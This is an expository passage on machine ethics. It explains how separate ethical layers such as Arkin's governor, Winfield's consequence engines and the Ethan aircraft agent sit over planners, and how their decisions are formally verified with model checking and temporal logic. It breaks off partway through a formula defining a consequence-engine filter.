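# Verifying an ethical layer placed over a planner or a learned system

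## What an ethical layer is and why it is kept separate

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines act in ways people would accept as right. It covers robots, aircraft and software agents that choose actions without a person approving each one. A common design adds a component, called an ethical layer, to check what the machine is about to do. The planner, controller or learned model beneath it, called the underlying system, is left unchanged. For example, if a planner proposes three routes for a drone, the ethical layer might reject the one that passes low over a crowd.

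Engineers like the design because the layer is small and follows stated rules, so proving it correct looks feasible. How much such a proof establishes about the whole machine depends on what the layer receives and what happens to its decisions.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations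 and works out what to do when those principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

An ethical layer is an attempt to build the explicit kind of ethical agent. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and a layer that only keeps a drone inside a permitted zone does resemble a cash machine's withdrawal limit. The important difference for verification is when the ethical question is answered. Designers of an implicit agent answer it in advance and can check their answer while they build. For that reason Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), call the implicit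 kind clearly better where it is feasible. They turn to explicit reasoning when the setting is too unpredictable or too complex for designers to settle every case beforehand.

The machine then answers the question at run time, so somebody has to establish beforehand that it will answer well. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give that duty to the developer or deployer, because an explicit agent is not a full moral agent. Moor proposed comparing the machine's decisions with human ones, or asking it for justifications, and building up confidence empirically, one area at a time. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have sought the stronger assurance of mathematical proof, which has shaped how they build the layer.

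### From proposal to action

Designs differ in detail, but a decision usually passes through four steps.

1. The underlying system proposes one or more actions or plans. Each of these is an option.
2. Some component works out what each option would do and writes the result in a form that the layer can reason over, typically a logical statement such as "this plan risks a collision with a person". This description is the option's annotation.
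3. The layer applies its rules to the annotations and decides which option may go ahead.
4. The machine's controller carries that option out.

Any of these four steps can fail while the other three work. The planner may offer nothing acceptable, an annotation may be false, the layer may pick badly, or the controller may fail to do what the layer picked.

### Arkin's governor

Researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of an ethical layer (Dennis and Fisher, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). The group built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. Arkin described the governor to Weng (*Technical challenges in machine ethics*, 2017) as a standalone component added to the end of an existing system.

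The governor sits between the controller that generates behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It intercepts any command that involves lethal force. An evidence process turns sensor readings and mission data into logical assertions, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark. The group explicitly assumed that the machine could identify targets accurately. A second process tests these assertions against stored constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, and each one forbids force under a stated condition. The prohibition that protects cultural property, for example, applies when the machine has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and state when the mission calls for force.

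The governor first checks prohibitions and vetoes the command if any applies. If none applies, it looks for an obligation and vetoes the command if it finds none, so an obligation here works as a second condition on firing. A command that passes both tests goes to a collateral damage estimator, which searches through weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anything else. The governor still blocks the strike if every combination does too much collateral damage for the target's military importance. After a veto, the aircraft resumes its mission and the planner receives a notice of which constraints caused the veto.

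Arkin's group tested the prototype in simulation, with a controller deliberately set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where the mission permitted attacks. The governor blocked the strike because the prohibition on attacking cultural property applied. In another, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed the strike because it found an obligation to attack and a weapon release position that spared both buildings, though the strike might kill the people in the taxi. A strike was therefore permissible only in the sense that it satisfied the constraints and damage thresholds people had entered, and the prototype's thresholds were hypothetical. The two scenarios, which the designers chose themselves, show that the mechanism runs but give no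 assurance about untested cases.

### Layers that veto, rank or propose

A veto suits a weapon because the machine can always hold its fire, which the governor's rules count as acceptable. Many machines have no option that is always acceptable. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describes an unmanned aircraft at an airport with three options. Turning left damages the aircraft and airport equipment, turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, and carrying on risks a collision with a manned aircraft. A layer that could only veto would reject all three and leave the aircraft with no instruction. Dennis's system, Ethan, instead ranks the options by an ethical policy, which is a set of rules ordered by how bad it is to break each one, and turns the aircraft left.

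Other layers rank actions differently. GenEth, by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, compares two actions at a time using a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts on example cases. In one application it chose among six actions for a simulated care robot, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medication. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built "consequence engines", which simulate what the robot and the people around it will do next. The engine scores each option on how close it brings humans to danger, the robot to danger and the robot to its goal, then chooses the option with the highest weighted total.

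*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes one of these engines, which ran on a small humanoid robot. The robot already had three levels of control. The top level set goals ("deliver package"), the middle turned goals into tasks ("pick up object"), and the bottom turned tasks into movements ("move arm up"). The engine formed a fourth level. Every few seconds it predicted the results of the current plan and checked them against Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. When it predicted a violation, it interrupted the plan and gave the robot a new goal. The robot returned to its old goal afterwards.

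That engine already does more than rank, and some layers go further and propose their own plans when the underlying system offers none good enough. Arkin's group built a different kind of active layer for health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose facial expression, which can harm their relationship with a caregiver. The adapted governor monitors the two people and does nothing until, for instance, one of them starts to shout. The robot then intervenes with a remark or a gesture.

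Most of these layers get their evidence from one kind of source. Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that one kind will not remain sufficient. A simulator can predict how near a person will come to a hole in the floor, but it is little help in judging whether a robot has overridden that person's wishes. They proposed an ethical arbiter surrounded by several evidential reasoners, each specialised in one ethical feature. Later diagrams of the design show reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. The underlying system sends its options to the arbiter, every reasoner contributes evidence in logical or numerical form, and the arbiter weighs the evidence and returns a result.

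Dennis and Fisher wanted the arbiter to be declarative, meaning that its program states the logic of the decision and leaves the order of computation to the machine. The arbiter is responsible for balancing several considerations and explaining the outcome, while the reasoners are responsible for assessing a situation quickly. Dennis and Fisher say the architecture solves none of these problems, but it does separate the reasoning over the evidence from the accuracy of the evidence, so an engineer can verify the reasoning without checking whether the evidence is accurate.

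### Why builders separate the layer

The main technical reason for a separate ethical layer is that it can be verified. The verification method that Dennis and Slavkovik describe checks what a system decides under every combination of incoming information. This is infeasible for a robot's whole control software, which receives a continuous stream of sensor values, but manageable for a small component that receives only a few ready-made statements about each option.

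A separate layer can also be placed over a system that nobody can verify. Ethan's builders assumed that testing or verification had already covered the aircraft's normal operation. They reserved the ethical reasoning for emergencies, in which the aircraft might fall back on planning or learning methods whose behaviour is hard to analyse in advance. If the layer chooses correctly from any set of options, the proof does not need to cover how the planner produced them. However, such a proof does not show whether the planner will ever produce an option worth choosing.

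Another reason to keep the layer separate is that people can read and change its rules. Arkin's governor paired each constraint's logical form with a plain-language description. Arkin told Weng that a system using a logic of prohibitions, permissions and obligations can explain its decisions to people, whereas a neural network may perform well without providing an explanation. Adapting the governor from weapons to Parkinson's care took much more than new rules. Arkin's group kept the basic arrangement and replaced the laws of war with guides to occupational therapy, but it also had to replace the constraint reasoning with a rule-based system. Layers that set priorities through numerical penalties, as in the robot with Asimov's laws, are harder to read, and Nallur warns that one typing error could reverse those priorities.

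Designers turn to explicit reasoning because they cannot foresee every situation, but Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, judge that rule-based methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict what decisions will come up. Arkin accepted this restriction. He never tried to encode all the laws of war, and he recommended the governor only for narrow tasks such as clearing a building. Ethan partly avoids the problem by listing kinds of harm (collisions with people, breaches of the rules of the air) instead of situations. It can then handle a new situation as long as the harms involved are of a listed kind and the annotations report them.

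Designers still keep the ethical layer separate, as they did in the early robots. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists newer governors, including an architecture called GRACE, that combine learned risk assessment with symbolic reasoning about obligations. They keep that reasoning separate from the pursuit of the task so that people can interpret and contest it.

### The case for ethics throughout

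In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls the two kinds of system in this dispute constraint-based and global. A constraint-based system is built on the assumption that not all reasoning involves ethics, so it confines ethics to a subsystem that guides or restricts the rest. A global system treats every decision as an ethical one. Dennis's group has built both.

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute are the most forceful critics of the add-on layer. Their paper *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015) argues that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into a machine's operating system. One of their group's examples is a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to answer an attack with violence. It has separate modules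 for self-defence and for managing detainees. As Dennis and Slavkovik report the argument, the architecture that holds both modules must itself be capable of ethical reasoning, because otherwise it cannot predict and prevent a conflict between them. A layer that checks the robot's proposed actions can detect the conflict only when the robot proposes to strike back. It can block the blow, but by then every remaining option may be bad.

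The builders of ethical layers have conceded some of this in practice. Arkin's full architecture also places ethical constraints inside each of the robot's individual behaviours, so a proposed action should already be acceptable before it reaches the governor. The later consequence engine received only a limited set of options from the robot's controller. Dennis and Fisher observed that the controller must have been using ethical considerations implicitly to generate those options, which means that some of the ethical reasoning took place outside the layer, in a component that nobody was verifying.

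The embedded approach has its own way of providing assurance. Bringsjord's group writes obligations and prohibitions in a formal logic and uses an automated theorem prover to deduce what the robot should do. The deduction is correct by construction, provided that the formulas capture the values of the community the robot serves. However, engineers can build ethics into all of a system's reasoning only if they can modify that reasoning, which rules out a learned model that nobody understands well enough to rewrite. For such a system, a separate layer may be the only formal option, even if it is brittle. The two camps have since written a paper together, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, including Bringsjord and Govindarajulu.

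### How common the design is

There is little published support for the claim, which people who work on ethical layers tend to make, that these layers are the standard design in machine ethics. Dennis and Slavkovik write that "most" systems place an ethical decision agent on top of an underlying autonomous system, but they mean most of the six they describe. Governors, consequence engines and Ethan plainly fit that description. GenEth fits in its later form, as a decision component over a robot simulator. HERA, which judges a given list of actions by one of several ethical theories, fits on a generous reading, and Bringsjord's system does not fit. Charisi and colleagues call constraining a system's choices by ethical rules the most frequent approach in the literature, but they are discussing only symbolic methods and give no count. Those colleagues include Dennis and Slavkovik, along with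 Fisher and Winfield, so the two statements are hardly independent.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines and classifies them by ethical theory, manner of implementation and technology. Fifteen of its entries use only rules or duties, and nine use only consequences. Most work top-down from a theory that people supply, and a little under a quarter combine supplied theory with learning. The systems most commonly choose or execute an action, while about 15 per cent of the papers describe systems that only judge an action and leave the choice to someone else. The survey does not classify systems by whether the ethical reasoning sits in a separate component, so a program listed as selecting an action could be a layer over a planner or the entire controller.

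A newer survey, *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), describes itself as representative, not exhaustive, so it can't show what proportion of designs use an ethical layer either. The layer is common and influential, and it may well be the majority design, but nobody appears to have counted how many designs use it.

### Two tools behind the proofs

Many of the layers that researchers have verified are belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent stores beliefs (statements it currently treats as true), desires (states of affairs it is supposed to bring about) and intentions (courses of action it has committed to). Its rules have the form "given this goal and these beliefs, do that".

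The term "belief" recalls what Moor, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, called the intentional stance, which means predicting a complicated machine by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The term is more literal in these programs, where a belief is a stored logical statement that a programmer can look up. When a planner sends an ethical layer a plan annotated "risks collision with a person", the annotation becomes a belief, to which the layer applies its rules for comparing plans.

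Model checking automatically searches every execution of a finite system to see whether a logical property always holds, whereas testing examines only the runs that somebody thought to try. If *M* is a model of the system and *φ* is the property, the checker checks whether *M* ⊨ *φ*, which reads "*φ* holds in *M*". When the property fails, the checker can produce an execution that breaks it.

Dennis illustrates the method with an agent that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. Each belief can be present or absent, so the checker runs the agent on all four combinations. When the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, both rules apply. If the program follows the path instead of trying to stop, the checker will detect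 the violation, but a tester who tried obstacles and paths one at a time would miss it.

Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, and twenty beliefs give about a million, so the method needs a layer with few, simple inputs. Dennis and Fisher's checker is a version of an existing tool for checking Java programs. It runs on the agent's program itself, which avoids the risk that a hand-drawn model differs from the code. The property still concerns only what the agent believes and tries to do, so the agent with two rules would pass the check even if its camera never detected an obstacle and its brakes did not work.

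## Stating exactly what is to be proved

The claim "the robot always acts compliantly" covers every step from proposal to action, but a proof about the ethical layer covers only the choice between options. Stating the claim in formulas separates these steps, which makes it easier to see which ones a given proof covers.

### The four claims

For a single decision, let *s* be the true state of the machine and its surroundings, and let *e* be the layer's estimate of that state, including the annotations. *O* is the set of options on offer. *C*(*s*) is the set of compliant options, those that break no rule in the true state, and *C*(*e*) is the set that look compliant according to the estimate. *L*(*e*, *O*) is the layer's choice, and *a* is any action that reaches the world. The sign ∩ stands for the members that two sets share, ∈ for "is a member of", and ∅ for the empty set.

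- Selection claim: for every *e* and *O*, if *O* ∩ *C*(*e*) ≠ ∅, then *L*(*e*, *O*) ∈ *O* ∩ *C*(*e*). Otherwise *L*(*e*, *O*) is one of the least bad options in *O*, judged by *e*.
- Availability claim: in every reachable state, *O* ∩ *C*(*s*) ≠ ∅.
- Information claim: in every reachable state, *O* ∩ *C*(*e*) = *O* ∩ *C*(*s*).
- Execution claim: in every reachable state, *a* = *L*(*e*, *O*).

The four claims are that the layer picks an option that looks compliant if there is one, that at least one option is compliant, that the options that look compliant are exactly the ones that are, and that the machine does what the layer chose and nothing else. If all four hold, the machine's action is compliant in every reachable state (*a* ∈ *C*(*s*)). The first claim, about selection, does not involve the true state *s*, so an engineer can prove it without modelling the world.

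"Least bad" needs a definition too. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives each rule a priority and counts how many rules an option breaks at each priority level. Of two options, the less bad is the one that breaks fewer rules at the highest level where their counts differ. Suppose an attacker asks a machine where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would break the rule of truthfulness (priority 50), so the machine should lie. The lie still breaks a rule, so it is the least bad option but not a compliant one. Options can tie, so the formula requires only that the machine choose "one of" the least bad.

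The example of a hospital delivery robot shows why each claim is necessary. The robot must stay a metre away from people and below a speed limit. A person is standing in the corridor ahead, and the robot can comply only by waiting. In each row of this table after the first, one claim is false and the other three are true.

| False claim | Options on offer | Annotations | Layer's choice | Result |
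|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continue, wait | Continuing breaks the distance rule | Wait | Robot waits |
| Selection | Continue, wait | Continuing breaks the distance rule | Continue, through a programming error | Robot passes too close |
| Availability | Continue, speed up | Continuing breaks the distance rule, speeding up breaks both rules | Continue | Robot passes too close |
| Information | Continue, wait | Neither breaks a rule, because the camera missed the person | Continue, to deliver sooner | Robot passes too close |
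| Execution | Continue, wait | Continuing breaks the distance rule | Wait | Brakes fail and robot passes too close |

In the last three rows the layer does exactly what the selection claim requires, and the robot still breaks the rule.

The information claim as written is stricter than it needs to be. If an annotation wrongly marks a forbidden option as compliant, the layer may choose it, but marking a compliant option as forbidden does harm only when no other compliant option remains. Engineers can therefore make annotations cautious, though the layer will then more often find no option marked compliant. In those cases the estimate must also rank the violations correctly, which the formula does not require.

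The execution claim includes timing, because braking two seconds late is a different action from braking at once. Some rules also concern the order of events, such as one requiring a person to authorise a dangerous action beforehand. Drechsler and Plump record the authorisation in the state, so the rule becomes a condition on the present action and the formulas above still apply.

### Being able to comply and complying

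The availability claim is that the robot *can* comply, but the conclusion is that it *does* comply. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) illustrates the difference with four statements about a car, no two of which are equivalent. The car *will* change lanes, perhaps only because it skids on a slippery patch. It *can* change lanes, but may never do so. It *sees to it that* it changes lanes, which makes the change its own doing. It *ought* to change lanes, but may fail to.

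Temporal logics add operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, □ means "at every moment from now on", and a system satisfies a formula only if all its executions do. The formula □ compliant therefore expresses the behaviour but not the ability, because linear temporal logic cannot state that some other execution was possible. Branching-time logics can, with the formula ∃□ compliant, which means that at least one execution complies throughout. But that execution may depend on help from others, such as visitors who keep out of the robot's way. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call this "collaborative possibility" and introduce a strategic operator for a stronger property. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩□ compliant means that the robot has a strategy that keeps it compliant whatever everyone else does.

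An engineer has to check ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩□ compliant on a model that leaves the robot's choices open, and □ compliant on a model that includes the program that makes those choices. A robot that could wait at any moment, but whose program always continues, satisfies the strategic formula but fails the temporal one. Research on shields, which block unsafe actions by learning systems, connects the two. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a winning state as one from which some strategy has only safe outcomes, and a shield as a strategy that stays safe from every winning state.

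With an ethical layer, it also matters which components the formula names. ⟨⟨planner, layer⟩⟩□ compliant means that the planner and the layer could keep the machine compliant by working together. ⟨⟨layer⟩⟩□ compliant means that the layer can keep the machine compliant whatever the planner offers. If the planner is opaque, the first, weaker formula is of little use, because nobody can show that the planner will cooperate. The second, stronger formula is false if the planner might offer no acceptable action, unless the layer has a compliant fallback action of its own.

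An ability also depends on the information the machine can get. Suppose a person is in one of two corridors, the robot's sensors cannot detect which, and the robot must enter one. One corridor is clear in either case, so the availability claim holds. But the layer's estimate is the same in both cases, so it makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. Fixing this requires a better sensor, or an option such as waiting that is compliant in both cases, rather than better reasoning.

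Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, distinguish an ability that an agent can "identify and execute" from one that may need "lucky guesses". The first kind is the useful one, but it is harder to check. If the agent always knows the true state, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If a strategy must prescribe the same action in states that look alike to the agent, the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which no fast general method is known. If the easier check finds no strategy for an agent that always knows the true state, there is none for an agent that knows less. If it does find one, an agent that knows less may or may not have a strategy.

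Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's other two statements also affect the formulas. In their logic, an agent sees to a result only if its action guarantees that result however events turn out. *C*(*s*) needs the same standard, because otherwise driving straight at someone would count as compliant whenever the person happened to jump aside. "Ought" also cannot mean "necessarily", since whatever is necessary happens and obligations are sometimes broken. In a logic that treats the two as the same, a broken obligation is a contradiction, so the logic cannot be used to work out what to do next. The "least bad" part of the selection claim is there to specify what to do in that case.

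### The proof and its assumptions

Engineers often prove things about a large system by assume-guarantee reasoning. They show that one component guarantees a result provided that the rest of the system meets stated assumptions, and they check the assumptions separately. For a layer that satisfies the selection claim, the result is:

availability ∧ information ∧ execution ⇒ □ (*a* ∈ *C*(*s*))

Here ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". By the availability claim, every reachable state offers at least one compliant option. By the information claim, that option looks compliant and no option that would break a rule does. By the selection claim, the layer picks an option that looks compliant, and that option is therefore compliant. By the execution claim, the machine carries out that option and no other action. This holds in every reachable state, so the machine always complies.

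Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, checked that whenever a robot searching rubble for survivors believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property concerns only the robot's beliefs. If the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, then either the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. Similarly, nobody can prove that a satellite will never drift from its set path, but its builders can prove that once its agent believes it has drifted, the agent will intend to return. That proof does not cover whether the sensors will detect the drift or whether the control system will carry out the return manoeuvre successfully.

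This method keeps the assumptions visible. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that a single model of the machine and its environment also contains assumptions, but they are implicit and even the modellers may overlook them. A proof of selection can also need assumptions. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues could prove that their layer would always choose some task only after assuming that its comparisons were consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). They warn that such assumptions may be false and suggest monitoring them while the robot runs. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) applies the same style of proof to abilities, so engineers could in principle divide up the availability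 claim too.

Somebody still has to establish the assumptions. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2024) consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The rule involves what a vehicle perceives, decides and then does, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. Leahy and colleagues think verification may be feasible within any one of these areas but is hard across them. They also find it unclear how anyone could verify that a machine's internal picture matches its surroundings, which the information claim requires.

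Since sensors and motors sometimes fail, the assumptions will usually hold only with some probability. Suppose each of the three assumptions has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each decision. Even with a perfect layer, the machine's chance of breaking a rule could be as high as 3 in 10,000 per decision, and its chance of breaking one at least once in 1,000 decisions could be as high as 30 per cent.

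*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) includes such uncertainty in the theorem itself. The shield uses data to learn a range of possible probabilities for what each action will do. The machine stays safe with at least a chosen probability if the true probabilities lie within the learned range. The data support this condition, which is the equivalent of the information claim, with a stated level of confidence, so a reader can see how far to trust it.

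### Whether the rules are the right ones

All four claims take the rules as given. If the rules are bad, *C*(*s*) contains the wrong options, and a machine that satisfies every claim will reliably do the wrong thing. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property. The first establishes that a program implements its ethical reasoning correctly, often by showing that it always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory, which is the selection claim. The second establishes that the designers chose the right rules. Dennis and Fisher compare this to the traditional division between verification (was the system built correctly?) and validation (was the correct system built?).

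The designers test the choice of rules on scenarios where people have already agreed on the right answer. In one, an unmanned aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its ethical policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft may have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The designers checked every combination of these and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. This check cannot reveal a concern that the designers left out of both the rules and the scenario.

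Scenario checks are still useful when the people affected have approved the rules, because people often miss what their rules imply. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home whose rules looked sensible but stopped it from evacuating people during a fire. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a similar fault without using a scenario. They derived the logical consequences of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal for how self-driving cars should behave, and found that its rules allowed a car to facilitate an accident. Neither method helps much with dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five, because people disagree about what the machine should do.

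### Acting for the right reasons

Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators long held that one can verify that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argued in 2013 that no model of the real world is precise enough to prove what an action will cause. They proposed verifying the agent's choices instead, with rules such as:

B(*φ* ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬I*φ*

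B means "the agent believes", ◊ "eventually", ¬ "not" and I "the agent intends". The rule means that if the agent believes achieving *φ* will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend *φ*. They call an agent "innocent" if it obeys such rules but causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate. They compare the agent to a human pilot. Safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to fly safely, whereas engineers can examine an agent's intentions in full. Bremner and colleagues repeated this position in 2019.

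The position limits its authors to claims they can prove, and after an accident it helps investigators tell a bad decision from bad information. But it covers only selection, one of the four claims. An agent whose every option is terrible can still have excellent reasons for choosing the least terrible one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge part of this limitation. They divide correctness into making correct choices given the agent's beliefs and having accurate beliefs, and they address only the choices. Their division omits availability, and they leave execution to separate analysis of the control system.

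The exact formula also matters. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues replace □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with □ B ¬bad, which literally means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. But they explain it in words as the agent never believing that something bad is happening, which would be □ ¬B bad. The two formulas differ when the agent lacks information. A robot with a broken camera may have no beliefs about people nearby. It then satisfies □ ¬B bad, and it also satisfies the rule about intentions, because it never believes that its plans will hurt anyone. It fails □ B ¬bad, which requires it to believe that nothing bad is happening.

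The comparison with human pilots supports the same conclusion. People do not excuse a pilot who hits something after failing to look out of the window, even if the pilot sincerely believed the way was clear.

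## Verifying the layer's choices on their own

Selection is the only one of the four claims that researchers have proved for running programs. They separate the ethical layer from the robot, give it every combination of annotations it could receive, and use a model checker to examine each choice it makes.

### The procedure

Dennis and colleagues described this method in 2013 for decision-making agents in general. For an ethical layer it has four steps.

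1. List every statement that can reach the layer from outside, such as "plan 2 is available" or "plan 2 risks harming a person".
2. Replace the planner, simulator and sensors with a small program, called a verification environment, that can supply any combination of those statements.
3. Write down the property that the layer's choice must have.
4. Run the model checker. It follows one run to the end, goes back to the last point at which the layer received information, supplies different information and continues from there, until it has covered every combination.

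The environment will supply some combinations that could never occur in reality. A successful proof still holds, since it also covers the real combinations. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the engineer has to decide whether the combination that caused the failure is possible. If it isn't, the engineer can exclude it, but the theorem then holds only on the assumption that it never occurs.

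### The aircraft agent and its ethical policy

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The agent, Ethan, normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. When no such plan applies, or the one it tried has failed, it requests new plans from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it risks breaking, and Ethan uses its ethical policy to choose among them.

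Dennis and Fisher define an ethical policy as a finite set of principles and an order that ranks them by how bad they are to break. Each principle has the form E*φ*, meaning that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *φ* to be false. The order is total, so the agent can compare any two principles, although two may rank equally. Every policy also contains an empty principle that nothing can break. It ranks below all the others, so breaking any real principle is strictly worse than breaking none.

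A principle such as "do not harm people" doesn't specify which aircraft manoeuvres would violate it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which describes the 2013 prototype, gives the example of moving ten metres to the left, which may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Their policy therefore lists concrete outcomes for each phase of flight and gives each outcome a numerical rank. Ethan prefers whichever of two plans has fewer violations at the most serious rank where they differ, as in Drechsler and Plump's definition of "least bad".

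In the emergency landing, choosing the field with people breaks the most serious principle in the policy. Choosing the public road or the field with power lines breaks only the least serious one, about property, and choosing the empty field breaks none. The four landing places give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. This table shows what the policy requires in each.

| Landing places on offer | Combinations | Choice the policy requires |
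|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| Road, but no empty field or power-line field | 2 | Road |
| Power-line field, but no empty field or road | 2 | Power-line field |
| Road and power-line field, but no empty field | 2 | Either (a tie) |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |
| None | 1 | Undefined |

The proof does not cover the last row, because Dennis and Fisher assume that the agent must select a plan in any situation. This excludes the case in which the planner returns nothing, though an aircraft that is low on fuel will still come down somewhere.

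The tie depends on the annotations. In the 2013 version of the scenario, the planner reported more about each place. Choosing the road would risk damage to critical infrastructure and break the rule against flying below 500 feet. Choosing the power-line field would do the same and also risk hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft, so Ethan chose the road. Both versions satisfy the selection claim, although only the 2013 version has a unique answer.

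Drechsler and Plump have their program report a tie between two actions as "underdetermined", so that a person or a further rule can settle it. They argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. Their program describes each action by six yes-or-no facts, so a comparison of two actions has only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to check exhaustively.

### What the aircraft properties establish

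The 2013 paper gives the formulas that its authors checked, for a scenario in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan first turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (rank 3) and with aircraft (rank 4).
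- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).

The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. In each case, if the chosen plan breaks the concern, then every other untried plan breaks that concern or another that is equally bad or worse. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

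These four properties are weaker than the selection claim. After turning left has failed, a faulty agent could choose the emergency landing over the return to base. This would be the wrong choice, because the landing breaks three concerns and the return breaks only the worst of those three. Yet all four properties would still hold, because the return to base breaks a concern on every list. Ethan itself chose correctly and returned to base. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Anyone judging such a proof should therefore read the formulas as well as the summary.

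The order of the ranks needs checking too. In the scenario where the brakes fail on the runway, the paper's text ranks damage to the aircraft as 1, damage to airport equipment as 2, hitting people as 3 and hitting a manned aircraft as 4, with higher numbers worse. The program printed alongside the text reverses the numbers, so that damage to the aircraft is 4 and hitting a manned aircraft is 1. With those numbers, the comparison rule would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned aircraft. The agent turned left, so this is probably a misprint. But a proof that an agent follows its policy would still succeed with the ranks reversed, whereas a scenario check would catch the error.

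The total order is an assumption. Ethan is in one context at a time, such as landing or taxiing, and each context has its own ranking of concerns. If two contexts overlapped, one might rank concern A below B and the other rank A below C, leaving B and C unranked relative to each other. The agent then could not choose between a plan that breaks B and one that breaks C. Dennis and colleagues left this case for later work.

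### The consequence engine

Winfield's original consequence engine added up weighted scores for each action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilt it as a filter that considers one kind of actor at a time, starting with the kind whose welfare has the highest priority. A simulator predicts the outcomes of each action for each actor, and a table assigns each outcome a severity of 0 for safe, 4 for a collision or 10 for falling into a hole.

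Let *S*(*a*, *h*) be the total severity of action *a*'s outcomes for actor *h*. For a set of actions *A*, the filter works as follows:

best(*h*, *A*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : *S*(*a*, *h*) ≤ *S*(*a*′, *h*) for every *a*′ ∈ *A*}

filter([ ], *A*) = *A*

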